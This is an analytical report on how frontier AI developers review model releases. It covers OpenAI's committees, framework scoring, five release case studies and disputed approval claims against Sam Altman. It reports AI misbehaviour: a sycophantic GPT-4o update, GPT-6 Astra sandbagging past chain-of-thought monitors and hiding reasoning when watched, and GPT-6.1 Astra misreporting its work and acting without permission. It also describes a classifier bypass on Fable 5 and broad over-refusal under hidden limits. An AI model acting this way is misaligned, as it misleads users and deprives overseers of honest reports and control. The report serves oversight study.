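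At all five companies, management has the power to approve a launch. None of the frameworks describes a committee outside management with a veto like the SSC's. Anthropic came closest, since its board learned of a decision in time to intervene, but the policy did not require the board's consent before launch.

The appeal routes are also narrow. An employee at Anthropic or Microsoft could report breaches of the policy, but one who thought the executives had followed every step and still reached the wrong decision had no formal way to make them reconsider. OpenAI's SAG is in a similar position unless its objection reaches the SSC.

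### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares such documents more systematically. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives reasons and any supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

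The governance group covers who makes decisions and who advises and challenges the decision-makers, as well as audits, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and its openness to outsiders. For example, one criterion asks for an executive whose main job is managing risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25%, and the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

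Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also scored an imaginary company that matched the best practice found on each criterion. It got 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median for real companies was 20%. This gap was the largest for any group of criteria. Governance is therefore where companies could improve most by copying one another, and doing so needs no scientific advance, unlike building a reliable test for hidden abilities.

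The study grades what companies have written, not what they do, so a company can score well on a long document that its staff ignore, or badly on a short one despite careful habits. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. They work for SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and one of them, Siméon Campos, helped to write the risk framework from which they took their criteria. Another expert might weight the criteria differently.

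Reading a company's framework alone can mislead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 understates the control over the company's leadership because it does not mention the SSC's power to halt a release that OpenAI's thresholds would permit. That power comes from the California memorandum. The low scores better support a narrower claim, that outsiders cannot predict from these documents what a company will do. The documents often attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to major steps such as a pause, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

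### Advice or a veto

The main argument for making a safety committee advisory is accountability. If only the chief executive can approve a launch, the chief executive is clearly responsible when it goes wrong. The executive also sees things the committee may not, such as the harm customers suffer while they wait for a security fix. A committee that can't block a launch may also speak more freely, because its members can raise a doubt without halting a product that hundreds of colleagues have worked on.

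The weakness of a purely advisory committee is that the executive can reject its recommendations with few consequences unless someone else learns of the rejection and has the power to respond. If the board is passive, a rejected recommendation may stay in a file until there is an accident.

A veto removes that problem but creates others. Management can bypass the committee, for example by deciding that a new feature falls outside "safety and security", a phrase OpenAI has not publicly defined. It can also send the committee the evidence a day before an announced launch, when refusing is hardest. Whoever appoints the members can choose sympathetic ones. The chief executive can also share the blame for a model with the committee that approved it.

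OpenAI has tried to combine technical knowledge with the power to overrule leadership. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of staff who know the technical details, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above leadership and has a veto. This division is sensible because the people best able to understand a model usually work for the chief executive and are badly placed to overrule him. But it works only if the staff's doubts reach the SSC without leadership filtering them, and the public documents do not describe a direct route from the SAG to the SSC. Automatically sending every SAG objection to the SSC would take very little effort and would make the veto much harder to bypass.

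A veto over releases also doesn't cover harm that occurs before a release. At Hugging Face, models under test caused the harm before OpenAI had asked anyone to approve a launch. The SSC's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it could have intervened if it had known about the earlier warnings.

### When a rival releases first

A firm decision rule may still contain an exception for competition. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

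There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent few attacks but still frustrate the security engineers and biologists who need it for legitimate work. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy allowed something similar if the company acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Meta's 2025 framework included the comparison with other models in its thresholds, rating a model's risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

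The objection is that the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers block 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests. If the first two only have to be somewhat better than the third, both could drop to 65% and still claim to be more protective than their rival. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening and found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent the worst cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether its model adds to the danger. A second unprotected model can add to the danger even when the first is just as capable, because attackers can switch to it if the first developer closes their accounts.

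At OpenAI, the SSC can demand safeguards beyond those in the framework, so it could refuse to let leadership use the exception. The mission-only rule should help the SSC by excluding lost sales as a reason. But a director could sincerely argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a careless rival, and the commercial case for a quick release would then count as part of the mission.

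## What committees have decided: ship, restrict, withdraw or shelve

The written rules leave so much to judgement that companies' past decisions are a better guide to what a review does. Five releases between May 2024 and September 2026, four by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, have enough of a public record to trace how the evidence led to the outcome.

### GPT-4o: a week of testing

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the first big test of the Preparedness Framework, then five months old. At the time, the framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it scored "medium" or below in every risk category with its safeguards on, a rule the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) restates.

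In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI's testers had compressed the framework's tests into one week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had chosen. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that the testing took nine days, with some staff working more than 20 hours a day. Their source said that the safety teams had begged Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had delayed earlier launches after such requests, but this time she told them the date could not move. OpenAI wanted to launch before Google presented its new AI products on 14 May.

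The preparedness team had anticipated the problem. One member told the Post that in April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests, lined up human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The fallback plan was sensible because it allowed OpenAI to hold its event even if the newest version failed, but it could help only if the tests found the danger within the week.

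OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The team member said a week was enough to complete the tests but that this was not the best way to do them. The two sides largely agree on the timetable but disagree on whether the tests suffered. In OpenAI's favour, the rush concerned the tests for catastrophic risks, and other checks had involved a wider group. OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts helped assess the model.

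According to OpenAI, the tests put GPT-4o at low risk in three categories and at borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. After the launch, a safety researcher told colleagues that the persuasion risk might really be high, which would have barred the release. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that a flaw in the later tests had produced the higher ratings, and added that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. The explanation about the flaw may well be right, but the article gives no figures to check it against. The claim of safe use is weak evidence, since people rarely notice, let alone report, that a chatbot has talked them into something.

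A hurried test is least trustworthy when the result is close to the pass mark, and GPT-4o's closest result was "borderline medium". Outsiders couldn't see the details until OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Four months later it released o1, a model for harder reasoning problems, and Kahn and colleagues heard similar complaints. According to their source, many of Murati's teams thought o1 was not ready, Altman wanted to release it quickly to impress investors, and management overruled the objections. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone of the board's safety committee defended the release as an example of rigorous testing. When reports of shortened testing appeared again in April 2025, OpenAI suggested they were not "very fair", according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

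### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o's personality in ChatGPT. The update was meant as a routine improvement, but the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this version passed review.

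OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with several other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

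Before launch, the combined update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release. Some found that it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

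OpenAI therefore released the update on the basis of good numbers, despite a vague unease about it. Its account does not identify the person or committee that made the decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

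The A/B test and the training both relied on whether users liked the answers, so the test was not an independent check on the training. Flattery is pleasant to read, and a model that had learnt to please people would naturally do well in the test. The expert testers were the only reviewers who were assessing something other than whether users liked the answers.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its process. Its existing safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users. It promised to treat a model's own behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as a possible reason to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to publish known limitations even for small updates. These are good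 changes, but OpenAI set no rule for how much concern should stop a launch, so a manager can still dismiss testers' worries when the A/B results are good.

### One Anthropic model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products instead of making a single yes-or-no decision about it. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

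Anthropic considered the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company tried to keep that ability out of Fable 5. Classifiers check each request and answer. They block clearly harmful requests (such as building a chain of attacks), ambiguous ones (such as searching a program for flaws), and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who slightly tricks the classifiers should then get only something in the margin, such as routine debugging help, but the model also refuses more legitimate work.

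Some of the limits were hidden, but only for about a day. On 10 June Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had reversed course after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers can at least go elsewhere after a visible refusal, but when a model fails at a task, they cannot tell whether the cause is a hidden limit or a lack of ability.

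On 12 June the US Department of Commerce placed both models under export controls, which barred access by foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Other companies' services lost access too. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told developers who used the model through Vercel that nobody knew if or when it would return.

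The government had learnt that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that this was minor because much weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. But the White House adviser David Sacks complained that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, according to a timeline on the website Agentpedia that cites Axios.

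If Anthropic's tests are sound, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, and Anthropic itself reported that government testers judged its safeguards favourably. The bypass also showed that the classifiers could miss a request they should have blocked, regardless of what other models could do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. When the new classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model.

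The controls ended on 30 June after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) counts 19 days because it includes the extra day customers waited. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, had already returned to some US organisations on 26 June with the government's approval. It presumably came back first because the government knew exactly who would be using it.

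The companies involved had no agreed way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. Anthropic has since proposed to score each one on four things:

- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. A scale of this kind would have shown the two sides where they disagreed, though it would not have settled the dispute by itself, since they could still have scored the technique differently.

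### GPT-6 Astra: Critical, and released anyway

OpenAI had a similar problem three months later. Its framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

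A Critical rating is less final than it sounds. In 2024, OpenAI's rules forbade even further development of a model that scored Critical with its safeguards on. Since 2025, OpenAI has rated a model's ability first and judged the safeguards separately. Astra's rating describes what it could do if misused by someone with the right tools, so it isn't directly comparable to GPT-4o's "medium".

The rating affected Astra's schedule before it led to changes in the product. In early August, when a Critical rating was still only possible, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. Over the following weeks, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

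The evidence on Astra's behaviour was mostly favourable. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also much better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents.

Yet Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how well the model can underperform undetected when told to. On questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's.

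In another test, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning once it learnt that a monitor was reading it, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything. A different monitor, which could also see Astra's actions, still caught every attack in that test. The UK government's AI Security Institute separately found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute ran out of time to test whether Astra could do so while working as an agent.

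This matters for the parts of the review that Astra passed. OpenAI rated it High but not Critical for biological and chemical risks because it stayed below the threshold on all four current tests for Critical. OpenAI corrects its biological test scores for open refusals. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% mark for experts, but it had refused many of them. Counting the refusals as correct raised the score to 90%, and OpenAI relied on that figure. OpenAI has no similar correction for a model that answers but quietly gets things wrong.

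OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for a staged release that at first reserved advanced security work for selected testers. In its announcements, OpenAI attributes the decision to "we" and names no person or committee.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card to add that the absence of failures in its tests did not prove the model would be reliable in other settings. Later that month, the UK institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported. This finding casts some doubt on OpenAI's description of Astra as its best-behaved model, although the two sets of tests posed different tasks. It also supports the caution OpenAI added to the card.

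### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release shelved

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (Israel National News) reports that CNBC confirmed the decision.

The new model wrote better than its predecessor and could finish longer tasks without help. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. But it did worse on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want it to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest about what it had and had not done. She said it also pressed on without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to a Greek summary of the interview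 by the news site Reporter (2026).

Jain presented this as a trade-off. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is useless for long tasks, but one that keeps trying to finish may treat a permission check as another obstacle. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Overstepping instructions and misreporting also make each other worse, because a user can undo the damage if the model reports truthfully what it did but may not know about the damage if it doesn't.

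Jain spoke for the company, but the reports do not establish who made the decision or how far the model fell short. According to Reporter, OpenAI is turning to future models, while Mint's wording allows that it could still repair GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain's statement that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users implies that the bar for internal use may be lower, so OpenAI could still be using a shelved model internally.

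The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the sycophancy episode to treat deception as a reason to stop a launch. It was also easier to make than it would have been in May 2024, because OpenAI's customers already had something new. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and added two more GPT-6 models on 22 September. Acting on the same test results would have been harder for a company with nothing else to sell and a rival's event the next day.

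### What changed a decision

| Release | First decision | Evidence that led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Release, with some multimedia features held back | None; OpenAI rejected the later persuasion results |
| GPT-4o update | Release to all ChatGPT users | Users' reactions over one weekend |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Strict version for the public, freer version for partners | Amazon's report of a bypass |
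| GPT-6 Astra | Delay, then release with advanced security work restricted | Tests of hacking ability, before launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | Worse alignment results than its predecessor, before launch |

Measured results influenced these companies' decisions more than staff warnings did. The testers who wanted more time for GPT-4o and those who disliked the April update had only their professional judgement, and both groups were overruled. The reviewers of GPT-6.1 Astra could point to a worse score than the previous model's. A comparison with an older model is hard to dismiss, but reviewers can make one only if someone has already built the right test. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process until after it had released a sycophantic model to the public.

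Both products had passed review a few days earlier, and both withdrawals depended on people outside the developers. ChatGPT's users exposed the flattery, and Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Three of the five decisions led to a restricted release, if we count the multimedia features that OpenAI held back from GPT-4o, while one led to an unrestricted release and one to a refusal. Tiered access, in which different groups get different versions or abilities, appeals to a committee because it avoids a choice between withholding a model from everyone and releasing it in full. Withholding a strong security model would deprive defenders of a tool for fixing flaws before criminals find them, but a full release would give criminals the same tool.

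Access tiers work best when the danger depends on who is using the model. Anthropic, for example, can give Mythos 5 to a security team it knows and withhold it from strangers. Tiers help much less when the problem is the model's own behavior, because a flattering model can mislead an honest user, and an agent can exceed its instructions for a trusted customer as easily as for a criminal. That may be why OpenAI withdrew the April update and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, while it and Anthropic restricted the models whose main danger was hacking. The division isn't strict, since monitoring can stop some of a model's own mistakes, and OpenAI relied on it when it released GPT-6 Astra. But monitoring protects less well against a model that gives a false account of its work.

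A restricted release also has drawbacks that a count of outcomes does not show. The developer picks the privileged users, and a small hospital's security staff may need the tool as much as a large bank's but have no contact at the company. The barrier between tiers is mostly software, and the Amazon researchers found a gap in it within days. When the government imposed its own restriction, by nationality, Anthropic could not enforce it and had to shut out everyone. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* concluded that customers should avoid making anything critical depend on a single model.

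### The reviews nobody hears about

These five cases are public because something unusual happened: a leak, an embarrassment, a government order, a record score or a cancelled launch. They therefore can't show how often release review succeeds. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, and it explained its review process in detail because one of them went wrong.

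Refusals are especially easy to miss. Murati sometimes delayed launches when the safety teams asked for time, but this became known only because anonymous sources mentioned it while describing the launch she did not delay. Kolter's two formal requests for a delay came out in court. When a committee stops a feature early, customers never learn that it existed, and the developer has little reason to tell them. The public record therefore probably makes reviews look more permissive than they are.

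Other gaps make the companies look better than they may deserve. A risky release that has caused no visible harm looks the same from outside as a safe one, and harms such as persuasion may never become visible. Developers also choose when to publicise their caution. OpenAI's confirmation that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra may have been entirely sincere, but it was also good publicity, coming after a summer of damaging incidents and in the same month that Altman joined calls for slower development.

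These biases have opposite effects, and nobody outside the companies knows which is stronger. The sample is also small and mostly concerns OpenAI, which has faced more leaks and lawsuits than its competitors, so other companies may have had failures that never became public. Calculating how often reviewers refuse would require a list of every review a developer held in a given period, including those for products it abandoned. Even that list would not show whether the refusals were right, because nobody can observe the harm a refusal prevented.

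## Approvals claimed but not given at OpenAI, and how sign-off can be verified

Before OpenAI had its current committees, it reviewed its models through a joint board with Microsoft, its main investor. That board came up repeatedly in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. In May 2026 the jury heard Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testify that Altman had wrongly told her a new model could skip the board.

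### The Deployment Safety Board

In its 2023 paper for the UK summit, Microsoft said the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) procedures dated from 2021, before any law required such a review. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release or before "downstream deployment", meaning its later use in another product or service.

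Staff at both companies prepared the evidence. Their files described how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, and covered attacks by testers and, where appropriate, evaluations by outsiders. By late 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

The arrangement's one clear strength was that people at a second company saw the evidence before a launch. But Microsoft was going to sell products based on the same models, so both companies gained from an approval. Microsoft did not name the board's members, explain how they voted, or describe any way for the board's decisions to reach the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who were supposed to oversee the whole company.

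It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. Neither company appears to have announced the board's closure, but the safety frameworks both published in 2025 leave release decisions to each company's own executives. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the joint process to evolve, so the board may have ended or taken another form.

### Three enhancements, one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the then-unreleased GPT-4. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter's summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly asked for the records and found that the DSB had approved only one.

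Some reports list fine-tuning and use as a personal assistant among the features that lacked approval, although the newsletter does not name the features. If those reports are right, the directors had good reason to care which features had been approved, because a review of GPT-4 as a chat model would have given them little information about a version that customers could retrain or one that could act for a user.

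The blogger thezvi gives the same account of the three enhancements in *OpenAI #12*, but he was summarising the same excerpt, so the two summaries count as one source. Hagey relied on insiders, and thezvi believes Murati was a key one.

Altman's claim could also have been an honest mistake, since an executive who hears that "GPT-4 got through" might take one approval to cover a whole package. Nobody has published the records Toner saw, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman misunderstood the decision or misreported it.

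### The exemption the lawyers had not given

The evidence for the second episode is firmer because Murati described it under oath. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her video deposition, in which she testified that Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

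Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer. She found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

Her quoted testimony refers only to "a new AI model". Hagey's excerpt, as thezvi summarises it, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In the same summary, the head lawyer denies giving the advice Altman attributed to him.

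According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued to the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati says there was one. Both could be partly right if the review came late, but a dated approval record would settle the question better than guessing.

Press summaries have added to the confusion. The Decoder says Altman gave incorrect information to the board during the GPT-4 Turbo launch, but Murati testified that he gave it to her. According to other reports, he claimed the exemption for a launch in India. That mixes up GPT-4 Turbo with a separate event, in which Microsoft tested an earlier version of GPT-4 there without the DSB's approval.

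| Claim | What supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told directors that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved one | Hagey's reporting, from insiders | Which features lacked approval, and whether Altman knew |
| Altman told Murati that the lawyers had exempted a new model | Murati's sworn testimony | Whether he misled her or had misunderstood the lawyers |
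| The lawyers had given no such exemption | Murati's sworn account of her check with Kwon; the head lawyer's reported denial | What Altman had asked the lawyers |
| The model was GPT-4 Turbo | Hagey's reporting; the argument of Musk's lawyer | Murati's quoted words do not name the model |
| The DSB reviewed the model | Murati's sworn testimony | Musk's lawyer contended that OpenAI released it without review |

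Murati is a credible witness, though not a neutral one. She testified under threat of perjury (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*), but she also runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI. Still, she never publicly campaigned for Altman's removal. She wanted him to remain chief executive, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, and she was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return in November 2023.

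Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included the exemption claim among dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty he collected for the directors. This is limited corroboration, because most of his screenshots came from Murati. Kwon is the only other person known to have first-hand knowledge of what the lawyers advised.

### What Altman, OpenAI and the jury concluded

*There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Molo asked Altman under cross-examination whether he was "completely trustworthy", a broader question than whether he had misquoted the lawyers, and cited former directors' accusations of dishonesty. Altman mostly asked Molo to direct him to specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations. Those answers neither confirm nor rebut Murati's account. OpenAI denied Musk's claims and argued that he had sued only after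 failing to gain control of the company. That argument bears more on Musk's motives than on what Altman told Murati.

After the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and staff pressure brought him back, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what had happened. Fortune (2024) reported that the published summary attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust" without explaining what caused that loss. The new board unanimously backed Altman.

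When Toner criticised Altman on a podcast that May, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, cited the review in reply. In a statement quoted in Gupta's *We Learnt About ChatGPT Launch on X*, Taylor said the review had found that the earlier board's decision was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". He added that the decision was also not about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

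Taylor's statement may be accurate without refuting Murati's allegation, because a finding about why the directors fired Altman doesn't establish whether he told them the truth about the DSB. A director can believe that a model is safe and still lose trust in an executive who misreports its approval. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) lists OpenAI's safety processes among the subjects on which directors thought Altman had lied or left things out.

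A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had accused OpenAI and its leaders of breaching a charitable trust by moving to a structure that allowed profit. The verdict cleared them of his claims, but it did not establish that Altman reported approvals accurately.

David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, testified that no board should accept an executive releasing a model without a required review and falsely telling others that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, who was paid $1,500 an hour, based this opinion on the events as Molo described them, so his testimony doesn't add any facts either.

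### When the executive under review reports the result

In both episodes, Altman was the one who reported the safety decision, and his launch depended on it. He gave the directors his account of the DSB's decision and gave Murati his account of the lawyers' decision. Neither account could be judged true or false just from hearing it, and Toner and Murati each discovered the discrepancy by checking with the supposed source.

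Murati worked with Kwon and could ask him directly. A part-time director must first suspect a problem and then know which document to request. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the board's job was to oversee the for-profit company and that its "primary way to do that was being called into question", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The directors had little confidence in the information they received. Windows Central, citing the Journal, reports that one of them learned of the test in India from an employee after a board meeting.

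A single discrepancy is also easy to explain away. Toner said on the podcast that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that the four directors who dismissed him took years to stop believing him (Fortune, 2024). Each explanation might have been reasonable, so someone had to compare the cases to judge whether they formed a pattern.

The directors eventually had to build that file by hand. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls that Adam D'Angelo, possibly with Toner and McCauley, asked him to collect supporting screenshots. The result was a 52-page memo.

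The directors' case against Altman was hard to use because it was built on private messages. According to thezvi, they felt unable to reveal that much of their information came from Murati, so they gave the staff almost no reasons for dismissing him. Executives then gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or else the executive team would quit. A register of approvals would have given the directors some company-owned evidence that they could cite without exposing an informant. It would have supported only part of their case, which also included complaints about Altman's ownership of an investment fund and his treatment of colleagues.

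A false claim of exemption is harder to catch than a false claim of approval. If someone claims a model was approved, a director can look for the approval record, and its absence is a reason to doubt the claim. An exempt model should have no approval record, so a missing one looks normal. The solution is to record exemptions too, with the reason for each and the name of the person who granted it.

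Some exemptions are reasonable. thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, thought that skipping a DSB review for GPT-4 Turbo was "not crazy", and a variant of a model the board had already examined might well carry little new risk. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the model in the India test did not present a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". An accurate exemption takes a few minutes to write, and a company that routinely writes them for harmless cases will find it harder to exempt a dangerous one unnoticed.

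### What a checkable approval contains

A sign-off is checkable if someone who distrusts the executive can verify it without asking the executive. That requires five things:

- a separate record for each feature, with the approved configuration, the evidence, the decision and the names of those who made it
- conditions that another person can test
- an expiry date
- direct access to the records for directors
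- release software that refuses any configuration without a valid record

Suppose a developer wants to add three features to a chat model: support for longer documents, customer fine-tuning and an email assistant. The reviewers approve the first and want more tests of the other two. If one record covers the whole package, a busy executive could truthfully report that "the enhancements went to the safety board" and leave the impression that all three were approved. Separate records would let a director who opens the register see that one feature is approved and two are still under review.

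The conditions need the same precision, so that a later reader can check them against the product. A reader can check "up to 5,000 business users, output filter on, no access to email", but "release with appropriate safeguards" is too vague to check.

An expiry date can catch changes that nobody reports, such as new jailbreaks, unexpected customer uses, or a filter altered by a partner. If an approval lasts six months, someone has to review the product again even when no other trigger applies, as with Anthropic's regular reports. Microsoft did something similar for Bing Chat, where staff updated their tests and measured the product again each time it or its protections changed. An expiry date also prompts a review when outside conditions have changed but the product hasn't.

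Directors should be able to open the register without going through the chief executive or relying on a presentation from the product team. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can see what the company's directors see, but that helps only if the directors see the original decisions, because a summary written by management would recreate the problem of 2022.

The release lock is the hardest part to build. When reviewers approve a configuration, the system records the permitted tools, filter settings, user groups and sales channels, along with a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. When an engineer starts a release, the software compares the actual configuration with this record and blocks the release if they differ or if the approval has expired. A fine-tuned copy has different weights, so it would fail the comparison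 unless the reviewers had approved fine-tuning under stated limits.

The lock is of little use unless it is outside the product team's control, because a manager who wants the launch could otherwise edit the record to get past it. Two reviewers from outside the team could sign each record, and any emergency override could automatically notify a director. Even then, software can confirm that a filter is on but not that it works. It also can't control a model that a partner runs on its own computers unless the partner installs the same check.

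### What other industries do, and the price

Google already has parts of this system for ordinary software. It has described an internal check called Binary Authorization for Borg, which confirms that a program has been through the required review before it runs in Google's data centres. Google built the check to stop careless or malicious insiders from running unreviewed code. A model release involves more judgement, but the final step of comparing the approval with what someone is trying to launch is much the same.

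European medicines law relies more on a named person. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a drug manufacturer needs a Qualified Person, who certifies in a register that each batch meets the requirements before it goes on sale. Inspectors can examine the register for at least five years. If an executive claims that a batch has approval, an inspector can therefore check the register for a signature. The manufacturer has to pay the Qualified Person's salary and store each batch until that person signs.

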